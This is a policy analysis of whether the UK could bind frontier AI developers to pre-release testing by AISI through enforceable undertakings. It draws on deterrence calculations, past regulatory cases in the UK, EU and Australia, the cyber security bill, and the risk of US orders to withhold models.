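| | Fine set by an Act | Undertaking with a court order only | Undertaking with a fine for breach |
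|---|---|---|---|
| Cost if the authorities act | £100 million fine | £1 million in legal costs, and a late test | Fine of 1% of turnover, or £100 million |
| Average cost, at a 50% chance | £50 million | £0.5 million | £50 million |
| Gain from skipping the test | £40 million | £40 million | £40 million |
| More profitable choice | Take the test | Skip the test | Take the test |

If a court order is the only sanction, the developer still gains £39.5 million on average. The court makes it submit the model, which it had already promised to do, and it keeps what it earned from the early launch. If Google had broken its cookie commitments, the CMA could have reopened its investigation, but in court it could have sought little more than an order of this kind.

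A second breach may cost the developer more than the first, but only if the court's order covers its later models as well as the one in dispute. Skipping the next test is then contempt of court, which can bring a heavy fine.

In this example, an Act and an undertaking deter the developer equally if the fine is the same. Any fine above £80 million would be enough to deter it, because the average cost would be more than £40 million. A deed that charged £20 million for a missed test would not deter it, because the average cost would be only £10 million.

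The chance of detection matters as much as the fine. AISI would soon notice the public launch of a model it had never seen, but it would be much less likely to notice that a developer had understated a model's test scores to avoid submitting it. If the chance of detection were 5%, the fine would have to exceed £800 million, which is more than 5% of this developer's turnover. If an independent checker raised the chance to 20%, a fine above £200 million would be enough.

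Real companies don't know these probabilities, they also care about things like their reputation and keeping their best engineers, and some breaches are mistakes.

When a regulator accepts an undertaking from a company instead of penalising it for breaking the law, other companies may conclude that they could break the law without serious consequences. An undertaking could therefore make its signatory comply while encouraging others not to.

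### Microsoft's missing browser screen

In 2009 Microsoft settled a European Commission case about whether it was using Windows to push its own web browser, Internet Explorer. It promised that until 2014 it would show Windows users in Europe a screen offering a choice of browsers. By November 2010, people had downloaded 84 million browsers through the screen.

Microsoft then left the screen out of an update, Windows 7 Service Pack 1. According to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2013), the screen was missing from May 2011 to July 2012, and 15 million users did not see it. The breach went undetected throughout that period, during which Microsoft sent the Commission a report stating that it was keeping its promise. Microsoft later blamed a technical error.

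The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, or about €37 for each user who did not see the screen. Jones Day (2013) calculated that this was 1.02% of the company's global turnover. The maximum was 10%. The Commission had reduced the fine because Microsoft cooperated.

Microsoft probably gained far less than €561 million from the omission, so a company that weighed the gain against a fine of that size beforehand would have kept the promise. If Microsoft's explanation is right, nobody made that comparison. A large fine can still prevent mistakes by giving companies a reason to check their own work, but this one came too late to help the 15 million users.

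It was also the first time the Commission had fined a company for breaking commitments, although it had made 29 sets of commitments binding. Companies may have kept nearly all of them, or the Commission may not have checked closely. AISI would be better placed than the Commission to notice a breach, because it would know which models it had received, whereas few Windows users would have noticed that a screen they had never heard of was missing.

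### Australia's turn against undertakings

Australia's competition regulator gained the power to accept enforceable undertakings in 1993, and by 2018 more than 20 Australian regulators were using them. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial services, was one of the heaviest users. *An empirical analysis of the use of enforceable undertakings* covers 414 undertakings that ASIC accepted between July 1998 and the end of 2015.

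The legal scholar Christine Parker, who studied the competition regulator's undertakings in the early 2000s, argued that they could get companies to repair harm and improve their compliance systems, which a fine alone does not do. Marina Nehme analysed 286 of ASIC's undertakings in her doctoral thesis, *Enforceable undertakings*, and described them as "an improved form of settlement". This work provides more evidence about the companies that signed than about whether their competitors behaved better as a result.

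ASIC commissioned a pilot study on that question in 2017. Researchers led by Dimity Kingsford Smith of the University of New South Wales interviewed competitors of companies that had given undertakings. Most of them said the undertakings had a deterrent effect, which the team had not expected, according to UNSW (2018). The competitors worried about cost, damage to their reputation and having outside experts inside the business. They also wanted to avoid harsher sanctions, according to ASIC's *Research study on Enforceable Undertakings released* (2018).

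The study was small and relied on what people said, without measuring how their companies behaved. Companies also have some reason to tell a regulator's researchers that they take its sanctions seriously.

ASIC published the results in October 2018, when its reputation was at a low point. A royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, had spent the year exposing misconduct in Australian banks, insurers and pension funds. Kenneth Hayne, the former High Court judge who led the commission, wrote in its *Final Report* (2019) that ASIC appeared to begin by asking "How can this be resolved by agreement?" when it should have been asking "Why not litigate?"

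Companies that gave undertakings often acknowledged only that ASIC had "concerns" and did not admit breaking the law. Hayne warned that such a company might treat its promises as a cost of doing business. ANAO, Australia's national audit office, reported that senators had raised related worries in 2014, including about weak terms and the use of undertakings for large companies.

Negotiation could also be slow. In April 2015 ASIC announced that it was investigating companies that charged customers for financial advice they never received. Three years later, just before the royal commission began hearing evidence on the subject, it accepted undertakings from ANZ and two businesses owned by Commonwealth Bank. Hayne found that, even then, some companies may have kept charging the fees until the commission examined them in public.

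But Hayne was equally critical of small fines. ASIC had issued four penalty notices to the insurer AAI over its advertising, and AAI paid them but maintained that it had done nothing wrong. The penalties totalled A$43,200, about 0.01% of the A$426 million AAI had received in premiums from the policies that year. An AAI executive said the general view was that "we should pay the penalty [and] move on".

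Hayne did not object to every undertaking. After an inquiry into its culture, Commonwealth Bank had given another regulator an undertaking to act on each of the inquiry's recommendations, with an independent reviewer reporting every three months. Hayne thought the inquiry had forced the bank to confront its failings more directly than its main rivals had confronted theirs. An undertaking with specific tasks and an independent reviewer is much closer to what AISI would need than a promise not to offend again.

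ASIC accepted an average of 21 undertakings a year in the five years to 2018, but only four in 2019 and 2020 together, according to Jones Day's *The Return of ASIC Court Enforceable Undertakings* (2022). In 2021 it left its "Why not litigate?" approach out of its corporate plan, according to Insurance News' *Dissecting ASIC's enforcement approach after conspicuous omission*. That November it issued new guidance that generally requires a company to admit which laws it has broken when an undertaking settles a case.

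Undertakings stayed rare, although Jones Day had expected them to become more common again. Dew (2024), in *Enforceable undertaking rise highlights ASIC’s return to litigation era*, counted only one in 2022 and five in 2023. ASIC accepted five in the second half of 2025, according to its *Summary of enforcement outcomes*.

Court penalties have meanwhile become much larger. ASIC (2026) reported that courts imposed A$830 million in civil penalties in the year to June 2026, including A$300 million against one trading firm. These figures show that ASIC has become tougher, but not that Australian companies behave better. Penalties could rise because ASIC catches more offenders, courts punish them more severely, or misconduct is getting worse.

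### BT and the water companies

The British evidence is just as mixed. In 2005 BT owned the telephone lines into most British homes, and its rivals had to rent them. Ofcom could have referred the market to the Competition Commission, which had the power to break BT up. BT avoided a referral by giving Ofcom more than 230 undertakings. It agreed to run the local network through a separate division, Openreach, which had to treat BT's rivals the same as BT's own retail business. A board with a majority of independent members monitored the arrangement.

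Ofcom could not fine BT for breaking the undertakings, but it could go to court, and rivals that lost money because of a breach could sue. Even without fines, competition grew fast. Rivals were using their own equipment on roughly 200,000 BT lines at the end of 2005 and on several million within five years.

Even without the threat of a fine, BT had a strong reason to cooperate, since Ofcom could still have referred it for a possible break-up. Its rivals also dealt with Openreach every day and would have noticed poor treatment. But the undertakings left BT owning Openreach, and in 2016 Ofcom concluded that Openreach still had an incentive to favour BT. The following year, BT agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company.

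Also in March 2017, Ofcom fined BT £42 million for reducing the compensation it owed rivals when Openreach installed their lines late. Ofcom could fine BT because it had broken a separate regulatory condition, not one of the undertakings.

The Environment Agency uses undertakings differently. A company that has polluted a river in England can offer to repair the damage and pay an environmental charity. If the agency accepts the offer, it can prosecute the company for that offence only if the company breaks its promise. In January 2024, for example, Yorkshire Water agreed to pay £1 million to two charities because sewage had polluted a stream in Harrogate.

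Payments under undertakings can be small compared with fines in criminal cases. In 2021 a court fined Southern Water £90 million for nearly 7,000 illegal sewage discharges. Southern's offences were far more serious, so comparing the two sums doesn't fairly show how lenient undertakings are. Charities near the polluted stream could spend Yorkshire Water's payment, whereas fines normally go to the Treasury.

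Ofwat, the economic regulator for water, has made larger deals. In August 2024 it proposed to fine Yorkshire Water £47 million for failing to manage its sewage works properly. In March 2025 it proposed to accept a £40 million package instead, only 15% less than the proposed fine. Shareholders would pay for the package, and most of the money would go on reducing sewage spills. Thames Water failed to offer an acceptable package, and in May Ofwat fined it £104.5 million for similar failings. Ofwat can also fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for breaking an undertaking.

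Neither fines nor undertakings have clearly solved the problem of serious pollution by water companies. The Environment Agency counted 75 serious pollution incidents by English water companies in 2024, up from 47 the year before. Thames, Southern and Yorkshire caused 61 of them, so Southern was still among the worst polluters three years after its £90 million fine.

These figures are too early to show whether Ofwat's 2025 deals worked, and some incidents result from old equipment that takes years to replace. A company's finances also limit the effect of a fine. Thames, for example, was so heavily in debt that Ofwat let it pay in instalments.

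### What the 2024 Act changed

Until 2025 the CMA was usually in the weak position shown in the middle column of the example. It could not fine companies for breaking most of the promises it accepted, as its consultation on *Administrative Penalties* (2024) explained. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 changed this. The table shows the maximum fines for businesses, based on the CMA's policy and Cleary Gottlieb's *Fines and Penalties Summary Table*.

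| Type of promise | Maximum fine for a breach | Maximum extra fine for each day it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Competition commitments | 5% of worldwide turnover | 5% of daily turnover |
| Merger and market undertakings | 5% of worldwide turnover | 5% of daily turnover |
| Commitments under the digital markets regime | 10% of worldwide turnover | 5% of daily turnover |
| Consumer undertakings | 5% of turnover or £150,000, whichever is higher | 5% of daily turnover or £15,000, whichever is higher |

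The new fines for breaking competition commitments apply only to commitments the CMA has accepted since 1 January 2025, according to the final version of its *Administrative Penalties* (2024). The fines therefore never covered Google's cookie commitments.

Companies can avoid a fine if they have a reasonable excuse. The CMA might accept a serious, unforeseeable computer failure, but it is unlikely to accept good commercial reasons for the breach.

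In consumer cases, a company that gives an undertaking admits nothing and pays no penalty for its original conduct. CMA (2025) also describes a settlement, in which the company admits the breach, pays a fine reduced by up to 40%, and agrees not to appeal.

Settlements avoid some of the problems Hayne identified. In June 2026 the online retailer Marks Electrical settled a case about how it presented optional paid services at its checkout. It paid a fine of £0.7 million, reduced from £1.2 million, and agreed to return about £0.6 million to customers, according to its *Conclusion of CMA Investigation*.

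The CMA settled seven consumer cases between April and October 2026. Over the same period it imposed more than £11.8 million in fines and ordered over £2.3 million in redress (Cochrane, 2026, *Direct consumer enforcement*). These sums are small for a frontier developer, but the legal limits are much higher. Five per cent of Alphabet's 2024 turnover is about $17.5 billion.

### Are undertakings a soft option?

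Critics reasonably object that a company that admits nothing can tell its customers and staff that it did nothing wrong. ASIC responded by demanding admissions, but Jones Day warns that shareholders can use these to sue the company, so companies may prefer to fight the case. A regulator that insists on admissions will probably get fewer undertakings, which is fine if it has the time and money to go to court instead.

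The lack of precedent is harder to fix. When a judge rules that a practice is illegal, every company in the market learns that it can't do the same. An undertaking usually leaves the legal question open, as Google's did. Regulators can publish their reasons, but other companies are free to disagree.

Undertakings can include compensation for victims. ASIC (2026) reported that in the second half of 2025 it accepted undertakings from the financial group Macquarie to pay A$321 million to around 3,000 people, more than A$100,000 each on average. Ofwat's 2019 case against Southern Water over false reporting included a £3 million fine and £123 million in rebates for customers. The regulator has to ask for such compensation, since a company has little reason to offer more than it needs to.

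Critics worry most about the signal that undertakings send to other companies. Hayne quoted the American scholar Malcolm Sparrow, who warned that a regulator that always prefers to negotiate is vulnerable to capture by the companies it regulates. If every case ends in a deal, companies can wait until someone catches them and then negotiate. A regulator can avoid this by sometimes refusing a deal, as Ofwat did with Thames, but only if it can impose a penalty instead.

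Supporters usually reply that undertakings are quick. Sarah Court, then ASIC's deputy chair, told Jones Day that they were fast, cheap and flexible, and could get money to consumers promptly. The advice scandal shows that they aren't always quick. They are when the company wants to settle and the regulator knows what it wants, but otherwise a company can use the talks to delay a court case.

A stronger argument is that a broken undertaking is easier to prove than the original offence, as long as the undertaking is specific. The Commission took less than eight months to investigate and fine Microsoft over the browser screen, because it only had to show that the screen was missing. Its earlier case, in which it had to prove that Microsoft had abused a dominant position, took more than five years to reach a decision.

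Cooperation can also give a regulator information it would struggle to get in a lawsuit. Google discussed unfinished designs with the CMA, which it probably would not have done with an opponent in court. This is probably the best reason for AISI to want undertakings, since AISI can learn more from engineers who want to help than from documents their lawyers have chosen.

A regulator can accept an undertaking from a company and still ask a court to penalise it. ASIC did both with the lender GoGetta, even though it called GoGetta's cooperation "exemplary". Doing both protects deterrence, but a regulator that always did so would give companies less reason to cooperate.

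### What changes with frontier AI

Hayne's central complaint was that ASIC accepted undertakings from companies that had broken the law instead of seeking penalties. This does not yet apply to AISI, because a developer that refuses a test breaks no law, so an undertaking would add a penalty where none exists. The complaint would apply if Parliament made testing compulsory and an authority kept accepting undertakings from developers that had broken the rule.

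The timing of enforcement matters much more for AI. Microsoft could restore its browser choice screen, and a water company can repair a sewage works, but a developer cannot recall a dangerous open-weight model after releasing it. Requiring advance notice and a fixed wait before release is therefore more valuable than imposing a larger penalty afterwards.

For the same reason, daily fines would be of limited use. Under the competition rules, the CMA can impose them only for days after it has served a provisional penalty notice. If similar rules applied here, a developer that launched a model without a test and gave it to AISI the next day might avoid daily fines altogether. The fixed fine would have to be large enough to deter the breach by itself.

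The penalty would only have to exceed what the developer stood to gain by skipping the test, adjusted for the chance of getting caught. That gain is limited because the developer would avoid a wait of only two to four weeks. The penalty would not have to match the damage a dangerous model might do, which could be more than any company could pay.

That gain could still be very large if a few weeks' lead won a developer major customers. Fines based on turnover may also lag behind a company's growth, because regulators typically work from its audited accounts. If a developer's sales had tripled since its last accounts, its maximum fine would be based on a third of its current sales.

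Reputation may add some pressure. Businesses and governments buy AI models for sensitive work, and a developer that had broken a legal promise about safety would have to explain the breach to them. The companies in the Australian pilot study treated reputation as one of the main reasons to avoid trouble. But customers in that sector had plenty of alternatives, whereas anyone who needs the most capable AI model may buy it whatever AISI thinks of its developer.

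AISI's help with safeguards gives developers another reason to keep their undertakings, since a developer that broke one might lose some of that help. But the developer could turn to METR, Apollo Research or the US government's testers instead, whereas AISI can get the developer's unreleased models only from the developer itself.

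## Why would a developer sign, and what if the US government objects?

A developer has some reason to sign an undertaking if it expects a harsher law otherwise, or if its main rivals accept the same terms. On 6 December 2026, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, weakened the threat of a law by saying testing before release should not become a legal duty. Ministers can still offer goodwill, and they have a cyber security bill that covers part of the problem.

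An undertaking could not stop the US government from telling an American company to withhold a model from AISI. But it could oblige the company to tell ministers about the instruction, and to keep the model off the British market until AISI had tested it.

### What could ministers offer or threaten?

Developers heard several warnings in autumn 2026. Ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, 2026). Peers wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026). A government spokesperson said nobody should assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). On 12 October, Narayan promised to "legislate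 wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office.

A threat like this works only if developers think it is likely enough to be carried out. Suppose a developer could sign an undertaking with a 14-day wait before each release, or refuse and risk an Act with a 60-day wait, the shorter of the periods Anthropic's chief executive wants in law. A developer that cared only about waiting time would sign if it thought the chance of the Act was above 23%, because 23% of 60 days is about 14 days. If it expected AISI to extend the wait to 28 days every time, it would sign only if it thought the chance was above 47%.

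This calculation overstates the case for signing. A developer could sign and still end up subject to the Act. The Act would also make rivals wait, so a developer might lose fewer customers by waiting 60 days under the Act than by waiting 14 days when its rivals don't have to.

The government could address the worry about rivals by having the undertaking take effect only when Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all signed the same main terms, and by letting each leave if another did. But any one of them could then stop it from binding the others by refusing to sign. Each company should make its promise to the Crown rather than to the other companies, because an agreement between rivals to delay their products could break competition law.

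A single set of terms would also appeal to companies that already deal with California's SB 53, the EU's code of practice and the US government's testers. But an undertaking would add to their paperwork unless it replaced some of it. AISI could accept documents that a developer had prepared for California or the EU, and could run some tests jointly with the US testers, but it couldn't promise that other authorities would accept its results.

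Government trust is worth more to a company if it leads to sales. But Google DeepMind's memorandum rules out any advantage in bidding for public contracts, and an undertaking would probably have to do the same. The government could still require AISI's tests for any model it buys for sensitive systems. This wouldn't reward signing, because the requirement would apply whether or not the supplier had signed anything.

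There is a good case for such a condition. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Narayan wants to use frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems. A model used this way could do a lot of damage if it misbehaved. But British government contracts are probably too small to change how a company launches a model worldwide.

### Which companies might refuse?

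The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives some idea of why a developer might sign. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025. Even with that incentive, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty.

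xAI has already agreed to testing before release by the US government, so it may not object to tests as such. It might object to a binding promise to a foreign government, given that it went to court over Colorado's AI law. X, its sister company, gave Ireland's regulator an undertaking only once the regulator had taken it to court.

Meta has published the weights of many of its models. Open-weight releases would probably face the full 28-day wait, which gives Meta more reason to refuse to sign than a company that sells access through its own servers. But Meta has tens of millions of British users on its other services, so it could not easily ignore a British regulator.

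Chinese developers have accepted some promises. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, signed the Seoul pledges in 2024. But if a Chinese company published a model's weights without testing it, a British ban on the official version would not remove other copies.

AISI can at least test those models once they are public. Testing American models also gives it some warning, because open-weight models still lag a few months behind them on hacking tasks. If AISI tests a new American model today, it learns roughly what anyone may be able to download within about half a year. As long as that gap lasts, undertakings from the leading American developers would be useful even if no Chinese company signed.

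### Could the cyber bill provide a backstop?

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill aims to keep essential services such as electricity, water and hospitals running. Under the version the government introduced in November 2025, a regulator could designate a company as a critical supplier if the company supplied an essential service directly and a failure in its systems could seriously disrupt the economy or daily life. The bill left most of a critical supplier's duties to be set by later regulations.

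The government tabled its AI clause on 19 October 2026. Smith reads the clause as letting ministers impose sanctions on an AI company anywhere in the world that refused an inspection or a compulsory test. It could even cover a developer because an energy company or data centre had built something on its open-weight model. That seems hard to enforce, since a developer that puts files online may not know who uses them.

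Ministers describe a more modest purpose. According to Muncaster, Narayan talked about reporting serious incidents and near misses, reducing AI risks to essential services, and making sure serious incidents are properly reviewed. Both accounts may be right, because governments often take a broad power for a narrow purpose and settle the details in regulations. Smith complains that the clause arrived so late that peers and MPs had only one real chance to examine it, on 26 October. The government's promised consultation on the regulations would partly make up for this, but Parliament would already have granted the power by then.

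In the version introduced in 2025, the maximum fine for the most serious breaches was £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. For Alphabet, that would be about $14 billion, based on its 2024 turnover. Whether a developer that refused a test would face a fine that large probably depends on the regulations.

Another set of amendments, from August, comes closer to the ban that made housebuilders sign. Ministers could order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a particular technology supplier on national security grounds, or to remove products they had already installed. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) explains that the government adapted these powers from the ones it used against Huawei in the 5G network. The public notice would have to name only the company receiving the order, not the supplier. That secrecy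 may suit national security, but it weakens deterrence because other developers might never find out that a rival had lost its customers.

The bill was close to becoming law at the start of December. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to look at the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

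Once in force, the bill could support some undertakings. A regulator might agree not to impose detailed testing requirements on a critical supplier that kept its promises to AISI, much as the CMA stopped investigating Google. But the bill is about cyber risks to essential services, so a regulator could not properly use it to get tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons. Its supplier rules also apply most naturally to models that an essential service already uses, and by then it is too late to test before release. And the bill appears to have no power to accept undertakings, so breaking one would carry no penalty of its own.

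### What is the least Parliament would need to pass?

The cyber bill is too far advanced for Parliament to add a whole new scheme, so the government would need another bill. It could be short. Its core might look like this:

1. The Secretary of State may accept an undertaking from a developer about testing frontier models, after publishing a draft and consulting on it.
2. If a developer breaks an undertaking without a reasonable excuse, the Secretary of State may fine it up to 5% of its worldwide turnover or ask a court to order it to comply.
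3. A developer with no undertaking in force must give AISI access to each new frontier model for 28 days before supplying it in the UK.

The 5% figure matches the maximum penalty for breaking competition commitments. The Secretary of State would decide on enforcement, so AISI could keep working with developers as a tester.

Leaving out the third clause would make the bill easier to pass but much less useful. Only developers that signed would risk a fine, so the law would give companies another reason not to sign. With the clause included, a company would compare the undertaking with the 28-day wait it would otherwise face. AISI could offer a usual wait of 14 days in return for commitments that are harder to put in a general law, such as notice of internal use or an independent checker.

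The duty must be strict enough to give developers a reason to negotiate. If the Act required only seven days, a developer would have no reason to accept 14. But the duty must not be so strict that companies leave the British market, which the government worries about.

As well as passing the three clauses, Parliament would have to define a frontier model, perhaps leaving the figures to regulations, and let companies appeal against fines. The Secretary of State would also need the power to demand information, because otherwise a developer could avoid the duty by claiming its model wasn't covered.

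### Would a legal duty cost Britain access to frontier models?

Reynolds gave the UK government's objection on the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*, saying that a legal step would be counterproductive if Britain "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he applied this argument to a duty to have models independently tested before release. Reynolds also argued that competition between the US and China drives much of the race, and that having rules with nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the companies and no rules.

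He pointed out that the most advanced models come first from the United States and then, after a delay, from China. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that regulating them is "not something any one country could pass a law for". *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear.

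Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. Developers share unfinished models partly because AISI can't punish them, so they might share less with an institute that worked alongside an enforcer.

Liam Byrne, whose committee had called for legislation in November, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right about the law, since foreign carmakers have to meet British safety standards for the cars they sell here, and Italy's regulator got DeepSeek to agree to terms although it had no office in Europe. But Reynolds was concerned that companies might respond to such a law by not selling here, and he didn't deny that Parliament could pass one. Judging his concern requires evidence about how companies would respond.

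The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) compared model releases in the UK and EU with those in the US, and found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Smith cites these figures as evidence that regulation is already slowing British access to new models.

These figures support Reynolds only a little. The UK had no frontier AI law, so its 7% must come from other laws or from commercial choices. The EU has its AI Act and stricter rules on digital markets, but its figure was only four percentage points higher. Even if those rules caused the whole difference, 89% of releases still reached the EU without a delay. However, a short delay counts the same as a complete refusal in these percentages, and a minor model counts the same as the best one, so a few delays could matter a lot if they affected the most capable models. The EU also doesn't make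 developers hand every new model to a government tester and then wait, so a British duty to do so might deter more developers.

AI developers have sometimes withheld products from a market over regulation and sometimes changed them to return. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU, blaming uncertainty about regulation. In 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the privacy regulator ordered it to stop using Italians' data, but it made changes and restored access about four weeks later. Both companies had plenty of customers elsewhere. The UK is a smaller market than the EU but a larger one than Italy.

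The present system doesn't guarantee access either. AISI lost early access to some models in September 2026, when no British law required anyone to provide it. Constantin reports that in the week before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called for testing before release to become the norm.

Fully voluntary undertakings avoid much of the objection, because a developer that dislikes a deed's terms can refuse to sign and still sell its models in Britain. The objection applies again under the minimum law, because a company that refuses to sign then faces a legal duty. Even then, undertakings reduce the objection's force, since a company could negotiate acceptable terms before deciding whether to leave.

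A lot depends on where the company has to delay a release. The draft undertaking for Google would require a delay worldwide, but the duty in the minimum law covers only the UK.

| | Wait in the UK only | Wait worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the developer | A few weeks of British sales | A few weeks of sales everywhere |
| British customers | Get the model after Americans | Get it at the same time |
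| Criminals abroad | Can use it against British targets before AISI has finished | Have to wait as well |
| Legal route | An Act or an undertaking | Realistically, an undertaking |

A wait in the UK alone would briefly cause the problem Reynolds described. British hospitals and banks would have to defend themselves without the newest model while attackers elsewhere could already use it. A worldwide wait is much safer, but Parliament would struggle to impose one on an American company. The company would have to agree to it, so an undertaking might achieve a worldwide wait when an Act probably couldn't.

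A UK-only wait would do less harm if government security teams and operators of essential services could use the model for cyber defence, under supervision, while AISI tested it. The Cabinet Office says two pilots with frontier AI have already helped find and fix over 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems, so even a few weeks without the best tools would slow this work.

### What if Washington tells a company to withhold a model?

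The White House did this in September 2026, and the illustrative draft for Google has no term to deal with it. The following terms would fill the gap:

1. If any government asks or orders Google not to give AISI a covered model, Google tells the Secretary of State within 24 hours, including whether the instruction is legally binding.
2. A legally binding order excuses Google from giving AISI access for as long as the order lasts. A request does not.
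3. In either case, Google does not supply the model in the UK until AISI has had it for 14 days. The Secretary of State can waive this for particular models or customers.

The distinction between a request and an order matters because most reports described the September instruction as a request. If a request excused a company from its promise, an official could cancel the promise with a phone call. But a company that depends on Washington's goodwill may feel it has little choice, and would probably comply and accept the consequences in Britain.

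A binding US order is different because English courts generally won't enforce a contractual promise to do something that is illegal where it must be done. In Ralli Brothers (1920), the Court of Appeal refused to make a charterer pay more in Spain than Spanish law allowed. If American export rules banned Google from giving a foreign tester access to a model on servers in California, an English judge would be unlikely to order Google to provide that access.

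Google could obey both governments by not launching the model in the UK. The US might forbid Google to share the model with AISI, but it is very unlikely to order the company to sell it there.

Giving notice may be harder, because an American order could forbid the company to mention it. Some internet companies have dealt with secret demands for data by regularly publishing a statement that they have received none, and dropping it once they receive one. Google could give AISI a similar statement every month. American lawyers disagree about whether this is legal, so the undertaking shouldn't rely on it.

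If Anthropic had signed these terms before the September episode and given AISI Opus 5.5 on 11 October, when news of the reversal came out, the 14 days would have ended on 25 October. British customers would have got the model 33 days after the first American ones. Mythos 5.1 went only to American partners at first, so Anthropic would have lost nothing by keeping it out of the UK. The suspension would therefore put the least pressure on a company when it restricted its most dangerous model to customers at home.

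Complaints from British businesses would put ministers under pressure to use the waiver. A waiver is still worth having, because a new model might be urgently needed to fix a security flaw. But if ministers granted one every time, developers would soon stop taking the suspension seriously.

An agreement with the US government would protect AISI's access better than a company's promise. The Cabinet Office said AISI's tests of the latest models went ahead "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", which suggests AISI needed both to cooperate. The UK and US institutes signed a memorandum in 2024 on testing models together, but it did not prevent the interruption in 2026.

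A stronger agreement looks difficult for now. President Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, and presided over the signing of a self-regulation accord, according to Butcher. Burnham plans to use the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common international safety standards. Even a narrow deal would help, such as a US promise to finish its own tests within a fixed time and then let AISI begin testing.

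### How would a British order reach an American parent?

If the American company that controls a model has signed a deed, the government can sue the company in London. Otherwise, the government's power over the company depends on whether the Act clearly covers foreign companies.

In 2021, the Supreme Court held that the Serious Fraud Office could not make the American engineering company KBR produce documents held abroad, because the Act it relied on did not clearly apply to a foreign company with no business of its own in the UK. But in 2024 the Court of Appeal let the CMA demand documents from the German parent companies of BMW and Volkswagen under the Competition Act. An AI law should therefore state that its duties and demands for information apply to any company that supplies a frontier model in the UK, and to the parent that controls it.

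Collecting a fine from an American company can be hard. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering its requests for information. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in a US court, refused to pay, and it had few assets in Britain to seize.

The leading AI developers are more exposed to enforcement in the UK. Google, for example, has offices, staff and a large advertising business there. But a fine on Google's parent company, Alphabet, wouldn't automatically let a court take property from Alphabet's British subsidiary, so the Act should make the companies in a group jointly responsible for fines.

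For a developer with few assets in the UK, restricting its sales would work better. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop dealing with a service that breaks the rules, and to order internet providers to block it. An AI law could give ministers a similar power over cloud companies and app stores that supply an untested model to British customers. This would work well against a model that runs on its developer's servers, though some people would get round a block, and far less well against an open-weight model.
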